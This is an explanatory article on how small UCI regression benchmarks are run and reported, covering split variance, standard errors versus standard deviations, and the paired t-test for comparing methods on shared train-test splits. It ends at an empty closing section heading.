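# Paired significance tests over random train-test splits in small regression benchmarks

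## How small regression benchmarks are run and reported

Regression is the task of predicting a number, such as the price of a house or the strength of a concrete mix, from measured inputs. Researchers who propose a new regression method usually test it against older ones on small public datasets, many of them from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) machine learning repository. They report the result briefly, for example that method A has a lower error than method B on the Boston housing data, and print A's error in bold or call the improvement significant.

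The reported error for each method is an average over repeated trials. The researcher randomly divides the dataset into a training part and a test part, trains each method on the first and measures its errors on the second, then repeats this with new random divisions. Each division is a split, and one run of one method on one split is a trial. A method here is a learning algorithm, which turns a training set into a predictor, the fixed function that makes the predictions. If two methods run on the same splits, their errors come in pairs, and researchers can use a paired significance test to judge whether the differences within the pairs are too consistent to be due to chance. How reliable the result is depends on details of the benchmark that papers tend to cover in only a line or two.

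### The standard protocol

Much of the work on Bayesian neural networks (networks that attach a measure of uncertainty to their predictions) follows the same evaluation procedure. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) established it in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, which introduced the training method probabilistic backpropagation (PBP). They randomly split each of ten datasets into 90% training data and 10% test data. They used 20 such splits for eight of the datasets, but only five for the protein data and one for the song data, the two largest.

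| Dataset | What the method predicts | Cases | Inputs | Splits | Test cases per split (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | resistance of a hull | 308 | 6 | 20 | 31 |
| Boston housing | median house value | 506 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Energy | heating load of a building | 768 | 8 | 20 | 77 |
| Concrete | compressive strength | 1,030 | 8 | 20 | 103 |
| Wine quality (red) | tasters' score | 1,599 | 11 | 20 | 160 |
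| Kin8nm | position of a robot arm | 8,192 | 8 | 20 | 819 |
| Power plant | electrical output | 9,568 | 4 | 20 | 957 |
| Naval propulsion | wear of a turbine | 11,934 | 16 | 20 | 1,193 |
| Protein | deviation of a structure | 45,730 | 9 | 5 | 4,573 |
| Year | release year of a song | 515,345 | 90 | 1 | 51,500 |

Within each split, they rescaled the inputs and the target to zero mean and unit variance on the training part, and undid the target's rescaling before scoring. All methods made 40 passes over the training data. The two competitors of PBP also had settings to tune, such as a learning rate, so for every split they held back a fifth of the training part and tried 30 configurations on it. The published table gives each method's average test error over the splits and its standard error, with the lowest average in bold.

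K is the number of splits, n_tr the number of training cases and n_te the number of test cases. For yacht, n_te is only 31. If a predictor is off by 1 unit on 30 of those cases and by 6 on the last, its root mean squared error (defined below) is 1.46, compared with 1 without the last case. In a protein test set of 4,573 cases, one error of 6 among errors of 1 would raise it from 1 to 1.004.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, soon reused this protocol to evaluate dropout, a technique that switches off random units of a network and that they kept running at prediction time to obtain uncertainties. Their figures for PBP match the original ones to the last printed digit, which suggests that they copied them and did not rerun the method. A fixed protocol makes such copying easy, but the copied figures may come from shorter training runs than the new ones. Mukhoti,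 Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, called the UCI experiment one of the most popular set-ups in the field and found that it had split into two versions. Some papers trained for a fixed and fairly small number of passes (40 for PBP, about 400 for Gal and Ghahramani's dropout). Others trained their own method until it stopped improving and compared the result with the old figures from those shorter runs. When Mukhoti and his co-authors gave dropout 4,000 passes, its error fell from 1.11 to 0.70 on yacht and from 1.66 to 1.08 on energy. The standard errors printed with the old figures, 0.09 and 0.04, measure variation over splits, so they do not account for the effect of longer training.

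Researchers have kept using these datasets through several generations of methods. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, used all of them but Year, which they dropped for its size. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) applies a much newer class of model to the same problems and reports errors of 4.72 on concrete, against 4.81 for its baseline, and 0.44 on energy, against 0.45. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also uses the datasets and reports averages over 20 splits. *Neural Feature Governance* (2026) keeps the 90/10 division, the 20 splits for concrete and the single split for Year. Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), in *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes*, ran nine of the ten datasets with five random seeds each. Small datasets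 are also common elsewhere in machine learning. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that more than half of the most used fifth of datasets on OpenML, another public repository, have fewer than 1,000 cases.

### Two measures of error

Root mean squared error (RMSE) scores the predictions themselves. If y_i is the true value for test case i and ŷ_i the prediction, then on one split

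RMSE = √[ (1/n_te) Σ (ŷ_i − y_i)² ],

with the sum running over the n_te test cases. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, and the root brings the result back to the units of the target, so an RMSE of 3 on Boston housing means errors of roughly 3,000 dollars. Some papers leave the target rescaled. *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling* (2026), for example, reports RMSE in standardised units, where always guessing the training mean scores about 1. Such numbers do not belong beside the others without conversion.

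Test log likelihood scores the uncertainty as well. A probabilistic method gives, for each test case, a whole distribution p over possible values, and

test log likelihood = (1/n_te) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, training set),

where x_i stands for the inputs of case i. Higher is better. (Many papers flip the sign, call the result negative log likelihood, or NLL, and look for the lowest.) When the distribution is a normal curve with centre ŷ_i and standard deviation σ_i, each term equals

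−½ log(2πσ_i²) − (y_i − ŷ_i)² / (2σ_i²).

If a prediction misses by 3, the case scores −2.5 when the method had set σ_i to 3 and −5.4 when it had set σ_i to 1. Overconfidence can lower the score a great deal, and needless caution also lowers it, through the first term. Dropout produces no single normal curve, so Gal and Ghahramani ran the network many times with different units switched off, centred a normal density on each output and took the logarithm of the average density.

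RMSE and test log likelihood can rank methods differently. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) demonstrates this in models as simple as linear regression, and it also happens in published UCI results. In Gal and Ghahramani's results for yacht, PBP has the better RMSE (1.02 against 1.11) but dropout has the better log likelihood (−1.55 against −1.63). Ortega et al. report two older methods on Boston housing with nearly equal RMSEs (6.49 and 6.39) but negative log likelihoods of 4,245 and 11. A few test cases to which the first method gave almost no probability would be enough to produce that gap, because the average is over only 31 or 51 logarithms in these test sets. A claim that one method beats another on Boston is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure.

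### What follows the plus-minus sign

Results in these tables take the form 2.97 ± 0.19, where the second number may be either the standard deviation over splits or the standard error. The standard deviation, s, measures how far the error on a single split typically lies from the average. Using more splits improves the estimate of s but does not make s smaller. The standard error measures the uncertainty in the average and is usually computed as s/√K, where K is the number of splits. It shrinks as K grows, but the formula assumes that the K results are independent, and results from splits of one small dataset are not.

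With 20 splits, the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5, times the standard error. In October 2016 Gal and Ghahramani added a footnote to their paper to correct an earlier version, in which the standard errors for dropout were too large by a factor of 4.5 (0.85 instead of 0.19 for Boston housing). They give no cause, but reporting standard deviations as standard errors would produce this ratio. If that is what happened, the result on a single random split of the Boston data typically differs from the mean of 2.97 by 0.85, so one split might well give 2.1 and the next 3.8. The average of 20 splits would have a standard error of 0.19 if the splits were independent.

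Papers still use both conventions. Ortega and his co-authors give standard deviations over five seeds, and for Boston housing they report 3.32 ± 0.97 for their new method and 3.22 ± 0.99 for an older one. The underlying spread is similar in Gal and Ghahramani's experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.85, but their results look far less noisy because the ± 0.19 they report is a standard error. Dividing 0.97 by √5 gives a standard error of 0.43, which is larger than 0.19 mainly because averaging five repetitions reduces noise less than averaging twenty.

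### Bold type and significance

Papers also differ in what they use bold type for. Hernández-Lobato and Adams bold only the lowest average error. On red wine, they bold PBP at 0.635 but not ordinary backpropagation at 0.645, a gap of about one standard error. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for methods on tabular data, bolds every method that is not significantly different from the best one. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (Procházka, 2026) bolds only the best method and italicizes those that are not significantly different from it in a paired t-test over 20 seeds.

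Papers also use the word "significant" loosely. Gal and Ghahramani write that dropout "significantly outperforms" the other methods on every dataset apart from yacht. Their table supports this on concrete, with 5.23 ± 0.12 against 5.67 ± 0.09 for PBP, but on Boston housing it shows 2.97 ± 0.19 against 3.01 ± 0.18. It gives no p-value for either dataset. The claim about Boston could still be true, since one method could stay 0.04 ahead on every split while both scores rose and fell together, but means and standard errors alone cannot show whether this happened. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) states a rule that A is significantly better than B if A's mean plus one standard deviation is still below B's mean. This threshold is deliberately cautious, but it is not a statistical test and has no known rate of false alarms. Because a standard deviation does not shrink as K grows, extra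 repetitions would also never help a small, steady advantage to pass.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is nothing to find, which here means that A and B are equally good. (What a test can show depends heavily on whether "good" refers to two particular predictors or to the learning algorithms behind them.) Suppose that A has the lower error on 15 of 20 splits. If the methods are equally good, and if for the moment we treat each split as an independent toss of a fair coin, a score at least as lopsided as 15 to 5, in either direction, has probability 0.041. This p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis, and not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

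By convention, researchers declare a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. In the coin example, 15 wins out of 20 are significant but 14 are not (p = 0.115). When two methods are equally good, researchers using this rule will still declare a difference about 4% of the time, and each of these false alarms is a Type I error. The 0.05 threshold limits the rate of these errors to 5% only if the test's assumptions hold. Splits of one dataset share most of their cases, so their results are not independent like coin tosses, and the true error rate can be much higher than 5%.

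A test can also miss a difference that exists, and its power is the probability that it detects one. If A would win 80% of all splits in the long run, the 15-win rule detects its advantage with probability 0.80. If A would win 60% of them, the probability drops to 0.13. A result of "no significant difference" from a low-power test therefore provides little evidence about whether the methods differ. Counting wins also ignores the size of each difference, which the paired t-test uses. The size matters when the gaps are narrow, as they often are. For example, *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (Goulet Coulombe, 2025) reports a modified network that outperforms the standard one by small margins on all eight of its UCI and OpenML benchmarks.

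Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, studied a related question on four of the UCI datasets (yacht, energy, concrete and kin8nm). They trained six methods on 50 random subsets of each dataset's training pool, at sizes from 30 to 500 cases, and scored every run on one fixed test set. From the spread of the scores they computed a minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap for which a new experiment of the same size would have a 0.80 probability of favoring the better method. This is a weaker requirement than power, because the new result must have the right sign but need not be significant. They also estimated the probability, given the data, that one method is better than another. For dropout against an ensemble of networks on concrete, using a score that, like log likelihood, evaluates the whole predicted distribution, that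 probability was 0.45 with 200 training cases and still below 0.95 with 500.

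## How much results vary with the random split

A benchmark score depends partly on the method and partly on chance, including the random train-test split. Many algorithms also make random choices during training. A neural network, for example, starts from random weights and usually trains on small batches of cases in random order. If a different split or different initial weights could change the score by more than the gap between two methods, a single trial is weak evidence about which method is better.

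### Test cases, training cases and the algorithm's own randomness

The choice of test cases can change the RMSE noticeably because RMSE gives large errors extra weight. Suppose a method has an RMSE of 3 on the 51 test cases of a Boston housing split, so its squared errors sum to 51 × 9 = 459. Swapping one case with an error of 3 for one with an error of 15 raises the sum to 459 − 9 + 225 = 675 and the RMSE to √(675/51), or about 3.64, although the predictor is the same.

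Random splitting often makes such exchanges. If 5 of the 506 Boston cases are this hard and the rest are typical, a random test set of 51 contains none of the hard cases in about 59% of splits, one in 33%, and two or more in 8%. The corresponding RMSEs are 3.00, 3.64, and at least 4.18. The five hard cases alone give the RMSE a standard deviation of about 0.4 across splits. Log likelihood is affected similarly. For a method that always predicts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, replacing one error of 3 with an error of 15 lowers the average log likelihood over 51 cases from −2.52 to −2.75.

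The split also changes what the method learns, since a hard case left out of the test set goes into the training set, where it may improve the fit or distort it. With 90/10 splits, the training set changes much less than the test set. Two random splits of the Boston data share about 90% of their training cases but only about 10% of their test cases (about 5 of 51).

The third source, the algorithm's own randomness, is absent from some methods. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, always returns the same predictor from the same training cases. Retraining a neural network on the same cases produces a slightly different predictor, and sometimes a very different one.

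### Splitting the variance

Eve and colleagues separate these effects with the law of total variance. Let g be the predictor that comes out of training and R(g) its average loss on the test cases, for example its mean squared error. Then

Var[R(g)] = E_g[ Var(R(g) | g) ] + Var_g[ E(R(g) | g) ].

The first term is the evaluation noise. If one fixed predictor g is scored on many test sets of the same size, its scores differ only because the test cases differ. The evaluation noise is the variance of those scores, averaged over all the predictors that training might produce. The second term is the training instability, which is the variance of the true error across those predictors. A predictor's true error is its average loss on new cases from the same source, and the average of its test scores approaches this value as the number of test sets grows. The true error varies between predictors because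 the training cases and the algorithm's random choices differ. The equation is exact for an average over cases, such as mean squared error. It is not exact for RMSE, but RMSE rises and falls with mean squared error, so it varies for the same two reasons.

Evaluation noise shrinks as the test set grows. If a predictor's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, evaluation noise gives its RMSE a standard deviation of roughly σ/√(2n_te). With σ = 3, that is 0.30 for Boston's 51 test cases and 0.03 for protein's 4,573. The noise is greater when errors have heavier tails, as real errors often do, with a few very large misses like the one in the example. Training instability does not depend on n_te. Even with a million test cases, enough to measure each predictor's true error almost perfectly, different training runs would still give different scores.

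The variance in the equation is the variance over fresh datasets, but a UCI table shows only the spread over splits of one dataset. These splits share most of their training cases, so they tend to produce predictors of similar quality, and the spread misses much of the training instability. Eve and colleagues measured this by repeating whole sets of splits on many freshly drawn datasets. Scores from the same dataset were correlated, mainly because the predictors had learned from overlapping data. When they subtracted each predictor's true error from its score, the covariance between splits typically fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The spread over splits in a benchmark table is therefore largely evaluation noise, at least for methods that train reliably. Zhan and colleagues kept the test set fixed, so the spread in their experiment comes from training instead.

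### The spread in published UCI tables

Ober and Rasmussen ran ten models under one protocol and reported a standard error with every mean, which makes their figures convenient to use here. Two of the models are plain neural networks, and the other eight are variants of the neural linear model, in which a network computes features of the inputs and a Bayesian linear regression predicts from them. All ten have one or two hidden layers of 50 units.

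Ober and Rasmussen do not state the number of splits, but they take the datasets and the experiment from Hernández-Lobato and Adams, who used five splits for protein and 20 for every other dataset in the table below. If Ober and Rasmussen also used 20 splits for Boston, the standard error of 0.19 for their best model there corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.85, the same as for Gal and Ghahramani's dropout.

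The table compares the plain two-layer network with the neural linear model that had the lowest mean RMSE on all five datasets. For the neural linear model, the last two columns give the standard deviation over splits implied by its standard error and the standard deviation that evaluation noise alone would produce if the model's errors were normally distributed.

| Dataset | Test cases per split | Plain network | Neural linear model | Gap | Standard deviation over splits | Expected with normal errors |
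|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 51 | 3.25 ± 0.24 | 2.91 ± 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Energy | 77 | 0.47 ± 0.02 | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Concrete | 103 | 5.13 ± 0.12 | 4.78 ± 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Power plant | 957 | 3.99 ± 0.03 | 3.70 ± 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Protein | 4,573 | 4.33 ± 0.01 | 3.88 ± 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On Boston, a model's score varies across random splits with a standard deviation of about 0.85, which is two and a half times the gap between the two models. Nine of the ten models have means between 2.91 and 3.25, so the split affects the score more than the choice among those nine does. If two models were run on different random splits, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 and would mostly reflect the splits. Pairing runs both models on the same split, which removes whatever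 part of the split's effect they share.

The spread on Boston and concrete is also nearly three times what normal errors would produce. A few very large errors or training runs of uneven quality could account for the excess, but means and standard errors are not enough to distinguish the two. On protein, normal errors would account for the whole spread, and the gap between the models is about ten times as large as the spread. Energy is the only small dataset where the gap, 0.07, is larger than the spread over splits, even though its test sets have only 77 cases. The spreads for energy and protein are rough because they are derived from standard errors with a single significant digit. Whether the split dominates the results depends on the size of the test set, how heavy the tails of the errors are, and how far apart the methods are.

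The log likelihoods for Boston are just as close together. The ten means lie between −2.85 and −2.58, a range of 0.27. In the example above, a single error of 15 lowered the log likelihood by nearly as much, 0.24.

Ober and Rasmussen also tested the models on non-random "gap" splits, which Foong and colleagues had designed earlier in 2019. These splits leave a gap in the training data, and the model must make predictions for cases inside it. On concrete, the best model's RMSE rose from 4.78 on random splits to 9.20 ± 0.55 on gap splits. The RMSE of a similar model, which fits certain settings of its prior directly to the training data instead of searching for them, rose from 5.17 to 7.33 ± 0.36, so the order of the two models reversed. More random splits would not have shown this reversal, because they measure performance only on new cases that resemble the training data.

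### Data sampling against initial weights

UCI tables usually mix the sources of variation, because each new split also comes with new initial weights. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied them one at a time. They chose five tasks:

- classifying the small photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset with a convolutional network
- marking which pixels of an image belong to which object (PascalVOC)
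- judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), with the language model BERT
- judging whether one text implies another (RTE), also with BERT
- predicting how strongly a short protein fragment binds to a molecule of the immune system, with a small network of one hidden layer

The last of these is a regression task and the closest to the UCI benchmarks. For each task they fixed the settings of the training procedure and then varied five things in turn: the data sample, the initial weights, the order in which the network visits the training cases, dropout, and data augmentation (random changes to the training cases, such as flipping an image). They used 200 random seeds for each one and held the others at their initial values. They also made 200 runs with every seed fixed to measure the remaining numerical noise.

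Bootstrap resampling varied the data by drawing each training set from the dataset with replacement, so some cases appeared several times and others not at all. The test set came from the cases left out. This resampling produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the order in which training visited the cases.

They then tested three methods of searching for good settings, such as the learning rate. They ran each method 20 times with a budget of 200 trials and kept every other source of randomness fixed. On average, the choice of settings caused as much variance as the initial weights did.

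Bouthillier and colleagues found that this variation was of the same order as the improvements that successive papers had reported on the same benchmarks. The average improvement was about twice the standard deviation of a single complete run.

A bootstrap sample changes the training and test cases together, so the main comparison cannot separate their effects on the variance. For the three classification tasks, however, a simple formula estimates the noise from the limited test set alone. If a classifier gets each case wrong with probability p, independently, its measured accuracy on n test cases has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). At an error rate of 10%, that is 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 test cases and 3 points for 100. These estimates came close to the standard deviations that Bouthillier and colleagues observed under the bootstrap, which suggests that the limited size of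 the test set explains most of the effect of the data sample.

It is unclear how far the result carries over to UCI regression. A 90/10 split changes the training cases less than a bootstrap sample does, which should reduce the effect of the data, but the test sets are far smaller than the 10,000 images used for CIFAR10, which should increase it. Because the sources of variation interact, their individual contributions do not add up to the total variance, so "less than half" compares two experiments and is not a share of the total. The study does establish, across quite different tasks, that researchers who vary only the initial weights miss the largest source of variation.

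### New seeds on a fixed split

Varying only the initial weights is nevertheless common, especially with deep networks. The researcher keeps one split, trains the network several times with different random seeds and averages the scores. Eve and colleagues explain what this can and cannot achieve by dividing the evaluation noise once more. Let δ be the difference between a predictor's test score and its true error. On a given split, part of δ is common to all training runs, because the test set happens to contain unusually hard or easy cases. They call this the shared part, with variance A₁. The rest depends on which of those test cases a particular run gets wrong. This is the fit-specific part, with variance A₂. For a single run, the variance of δ is A₁ + A₂. Given the split, the runs are independent of one another, so the average over K runs has variance

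A₁ + A₂/K.

Averaging over more runs shrinks A₂ towards zero but doesn't change A₁. In the Boston example, if the test set contains a case that the network always misses by 15, every run comes out near 3.64, and so does the average. Using new seeds also averages out differences in true error caused by the algorithm's random choices, but not those caused by the training cases, which are the same in every run.

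Eve and colleagues compared two ways of training an algorithm 20 times, using 1,000 simulated linear regression datasets with 100 training cases and 25 test cases each. On each dataset, they trained every algorithm 20 times on a single split with different random seeds, and once on each of 20 fresh splits. They estimated each predictor's true error from 100,000 further simulated cases and subtracted it from the test score, so that only evaluation noise remained. Fresh splits gave the more precise average for every algorithm they tried.

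| Algorithm | Share of evaluation noise that changes between runs on one split | Standard deviation with one split, relative to fresh splits |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0% | 1.9 times |
| Extra trees (average of 200 randomised decision trees) | 1% | 1.9 times |
| Neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units | 55% | 1.7 times |
| Random features (ridge regression on 50 randomly drawn functions of the inputs) | 65% | 2.0 times |

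The figure was also 1.7 for gradient boosting, which builds a predictor from a sequence of small decision trees. The advantage is similar for all the algorithms because each has a shared part, which fresh splits reduce.

The first column also shows how far new seeds can reduce the noise. For the neural network, runs on the same split share 45% of the noise variance. Averaging 20 runs on one split therefore leaves 0.45 + 0.55/20, or about 48%, of the variance of a single run, and averaging a thousand would still leave 45%. For ridge regression all 20 runs are identical, so 19 of them add no information. For random features, averaging 20 runs on one split reduced the noise as much as a test set 2.3 times as large would, and averaging 20 fresh splits as much as one 9.3 times as large. These factors come from simulated data with a linear relationship and would differ on Boston or concrete, but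 the algebra behind them applies to any benchmark with a fixed split.

The plus-minus figure reported with such an average can mislead. Ridge regression run 20 times on one split would have a standard deviation of zero, although a new split might change the score a great deal. A network's standard deviation would be above zero, but it would still leave out the variation between splits. Comparisons have the same problem. If the test set happens to contain several cases that suit method A, then A may win all 20 runs, but those wins are mostly one piece of evidence counted 20 times.

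Bouthillier and colleagues found much the same on real data. They compared faster procedures with an ideal one that repeats everything for each run, including the search for settings. The faster procedures searched only once, then made up to 100 further runs, randomising some or all of the other sources of variation. When only the initial weights were randomised, the average over many runs was at best about as precise as the average over two ideal runs. Randomising only the data gave the precision of 2 to 10 ideal runs, depending on the task, and randomising everything except the search gave that of 2 to 100. The faster procedures took 21 hours for 100 runs, while the ideal one took 1,070. Randomising more sources takes no extra computing time, and it helps because runs that share an arbitrary choice also share the error it causes, which averaging does not remove.

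### When the split matters less

Evaluation noise decreases as test sets grow. In simulations by Eve and colleagues, its variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of test cases, to within about 20%, for test sets up to 20 times the original size. The clearest example in the UCI tables is the protein dataset, where any single split would very probably have put the neural linear model ahead of the plain network. The same is true of the power plant dataset, to a lesser degree.

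Very unstable training can also affect results more than the choice of test cases does. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of reviews from 3,000 training examples. XLM-RoBERTa usually scored higher, but in some runs its training failed and its accuracy dropped so far that its average was slightly below BERT's. A single split ranked BERT first in only 24% of the 50 repetitions. Enlarging the test set did not help, because a larger test set measures one training run more precisely but gives no information about other runs that might have failed. Averaging over 20 splits ranked BERT first in 56% of repetitions. The extra splits helped here mainly because each one included a new training run.

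Such failures can be rare enough that a typical benchmark includes none. In a simulated regression experiment, Eve and colleagues chose a neural network's settings by random search, and 51 of 20,000 fits had a test error more than ten times the median. At that rate, only about 5% of experiments with 20 splits would include at least one failure, but in those experiments a single score could determine the result of the comparison.

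A method's settings can matter more than the split even when training does not fail. Ober and Rasmussen reran their models with untuned settings that a practitioner might reasonably pick. On Boston, the best model's RMSE rose from 2.91 to 3.55, an increase smaller than the standard deviation over splits, but its log likelihood fell from −2.58 to −7.76. That drop is about 19 times the range of log likelihoods among the ten tuned models. On red wine, the log likelihood of another neural linear model fell from −0.98 to −195. Lucky splits could not plausibly make up differences this large, so tuning can decide a comparison between a tuned method and an untuned one, however many splits the researcher uses.

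## The paired t-test and what has to be matched

On the small UCI datasets, changing the random split can change a method's error by more than the difference between most methods. Much of this variation is shared, because a test set with several hard cases tends to raise every method's error. If two methods run on the same splits, a researcher can cancel the shared variation by subtracting one error from the other within each split, and then test the differences. If one method also had longer training or more thorough tuning, that advantage stays in every difference, and the test can't separate it from the advantage of a better method.

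### How pairing reduces the noise

Let A_k and B_k be the errors of the two methods on split k, and let d_k = A_k − B_k be the paired difference. For RMSE, a negative d_k means that A did better. Across splits, A's error has standard deviation σ_A, B's has σ_B, and the two have correlation ρ. On any one split, A's error lies some amount a above or below its mean, and B's lies an amount b from its own mean. The difference then lies a − b from its mean, and the square of that is a² + b² − 2ab. Averaging over splits turns a² and b² into the two variances and ab into the covariance, which equals ρσ_Aσ_B, so

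Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

If the methods ran on separate random splits, ρ would be zero and the variances would add. When both standard deviations equal σ, the difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1−ρ)), which is 1.41σ at ρ = 0, 0.45σ at ρ = 0.9 and 0.20σ at ρ = 0.98. If splits were independent, a researcher who didn't pair would need 1/(1−ρ) times as many for the same precision, or 10 times as many at ρ = 0.9 and 50 times as many at ρ = 0.98. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies the same formula to language models that answer the same test questions, and calls the gain "free" because it takes no extra runs.

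The correlation arises partly because some of the error on each test case is beyond the reach of any method. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, works this out for squared error. Let μ be the average target value among cases with the same inputs, y the value of this particular case, and f_A and f_B the two predictions. Then

(f_A − y)² − (f_B − y)² = (f_A − μ)² − (f_B − μ)² + 2(f_B − f_A)(y − μ).

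Each squared error contains the unpredictable part (y − μ)², which cancels in the difference. Suppose that houses of a certain description sell for μ = 20 (in thousands of dollars) on average, but one in the test set sold for y = 35. If A predicts 20 and B predicts 21, their squared errors are 225 and 196, which differ by only 29. The difference still contains some noise, which is why B has the smaller error on this house even though A's prediction is better on average. But this noise is proportional to the gap between the predictions. Two methods that predict nearly the same values therefore have highly correlated errors and gain more from pairing than methods whose predictions are very different.

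RMSE behaves similarly. In the earlier Boston example, swapping an error of 3 for one of 15 raised the RMSE from 3.00 to 3.64. If a second method starts at 3.10, the same swap raises its RMSE to 3.72. Both scores rise by more than 0.6, but the difference between them only shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08.

Methods can share random seeds as well as splits, but this helps only if a seed affects both methods similarly. For an average over n runs, *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) gives the reduction in variance as (2/n)ρσ₁σ₀, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two systems and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Pairing therefore has no effect on the variance when the outcomes are uncorrelated, and increases it when they are negatively correlated. Two versions of one network that differ only in a penalty can start from identical weights, so a shared seed may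 help. Two different architectures use the same random numbers in different places, so the seed's effects on them probably have little in common by the end of training.

### The plain paired t-test

The following invented results for five splits show how the test works.

| | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Split 4 | Split 5 | Mean ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.90 ± 0.29 |
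| Method B | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.10 ± 0.25 |
| Difference d_k | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.20 ± 0.04 |

1. Compute the difference d_k on each of the K splits.
2. Average the differences to get d̄, here −0.20.
3. Compute their standard deviation, s_d = √[ Σ(d_k − d̄)² / (K−1) ], here 0.10.
4. Divide the mean by its standard error: t = d̄ / (s_d √(1/K)), here −0.20 / (0.10 × 0.447) = −4.47.
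5. Compare t with Student's t distribution with K−1 degrees of freedom. This curve resembles the normal curve but has heavier tails, which allow for the error in estimating s_d from a few values.

The null hypothesis is that the mean difference is zero. With five splits, the result is significant at the 0.05 level if t is above 2.78 or below −2.78, and with 20 splits the threshold falls to 2.09. Here p = 0.011. If we ignored the pairing, we would combine the two methods' standard errors into √(0.29² + 0.25²) = 0.38 and get t = −0.52, which is far from significant.

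The test assumes that the differences are independent draws from a single, roughly normal distribution. The two columns of errors may be strongly correlated with each other, and each may be far from normal, as long as the differences meet these conditions. Normality matters less as K grows, because the mean of many independent draws is close to normal even when the draws are not. But independence matters at any K, and random splits of one dataset violate it because they reuse the same cases. For this reason, *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), which describes the procedure with 30 or more splits, advises against using it.

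Researchers have used the plain paired t-test anyway. *CleanML* (2019), a study of how data cleaning affects classifiers, applied it to 20 random splits per experiment and reported a direction, better or worse, only if the two-sided test was significant. Choosing a one-sided test after seeing which method is ahead doubles the rate of false alarms. *An Empirical Comparison of V-fold Penalisation and Cross Validation for Model Selection* (Dhanjal, Baskiotis and colleagues, 2018) compared ways of choosing a regression method's settings on ten datasets from UCI and a similar collection, DELVE. It used 100 splits of each dataset, declared a difference significant at p < 0.1, and counted wins, draws and losses. With 100 splits and that threshold, a mean difference of 0.17 standard deviations is enough for a win, whereas 20 splits at the usual 0.05 level require 0.47. Adding splits lowers the difference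 needed for significance in the plain test, whether or not the splits bring new information. For regression trees, none of the differences were significant when the settings were chosen with six or more folds, and Dhanjal and colleagues described the methods there as identical, although a non-significant test does not establish that.

### A comparison that the printed numbers cannot settle

Most papers print only each method's mean and standard error, which leaves out the correlation. Suppose B's five errors in the table of invented results had come in the order 2.5, 3.0, 2.8, 4.0, 3.2. A published table would still show B's mean and standard error as 3.10 ± 0.25, but the differences would range from −0.9 to 0.9, and t would be −0.63 instead of −4.47.

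The same uncertainty affects real results. On Boston housing, Ober and Rasmussen report an RMSE of 2.91 ± 0.19 for their best neural linear model and 3.05 ± 0.23 for a close relative that fits the settings of its prior directly to the training data. The gap is 0.14. Dividing the variance formula by the number of splits gives the same formula for standard errors, so the standard error of the mean difference is

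√(0.19² + 0.23² − 2ρ × 0.19 × 0.23).

If the paper used 20 splits, as in the protocol it followed, t depends on the correlation as follows. The three correlations are assumptions, since the paper does not report the real one.

| Assumed correlation | Standard error of the difference | Size of t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.298 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.98 | 0.058 | 2.4 | 0.03 |

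The difference becomes significant once the correlation passes about 0.967, and two similar networks on the same splits could plausibly fall on either side of that value. Even if the correlation were known to be 0.98, rounding to two decimals would leave t anywhere between 2.0 and 2.9, because the variance of the difference is then much smaller than the two numbers subtracted to get it. Means with standard errors are therefore not enough to decide a paired comparison. Overlapping error bars do not show that the methods are equal, and assuming a high correlation can make the same gap look convincing.

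Papers need to publish each method's error on each split. These 20 numbers per method, dataset and measure fit easily into a supplementary file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends summarizing the results with the mean paired difference, its standard error, an interval around it, and the correlation between the two systems' scores. That summary would settle the Boston example, but the individual results also reveal outliers and let later researchers compare new methods with old ones, provided the splits are available too. Current guidelines call for less than this. The item on statistical significance in the checklist of the machine learning conference NeurIPS mainly covers error bars for each method separately, which, as Williams points out, do not account for pairing.

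### What has to be matched besides the split

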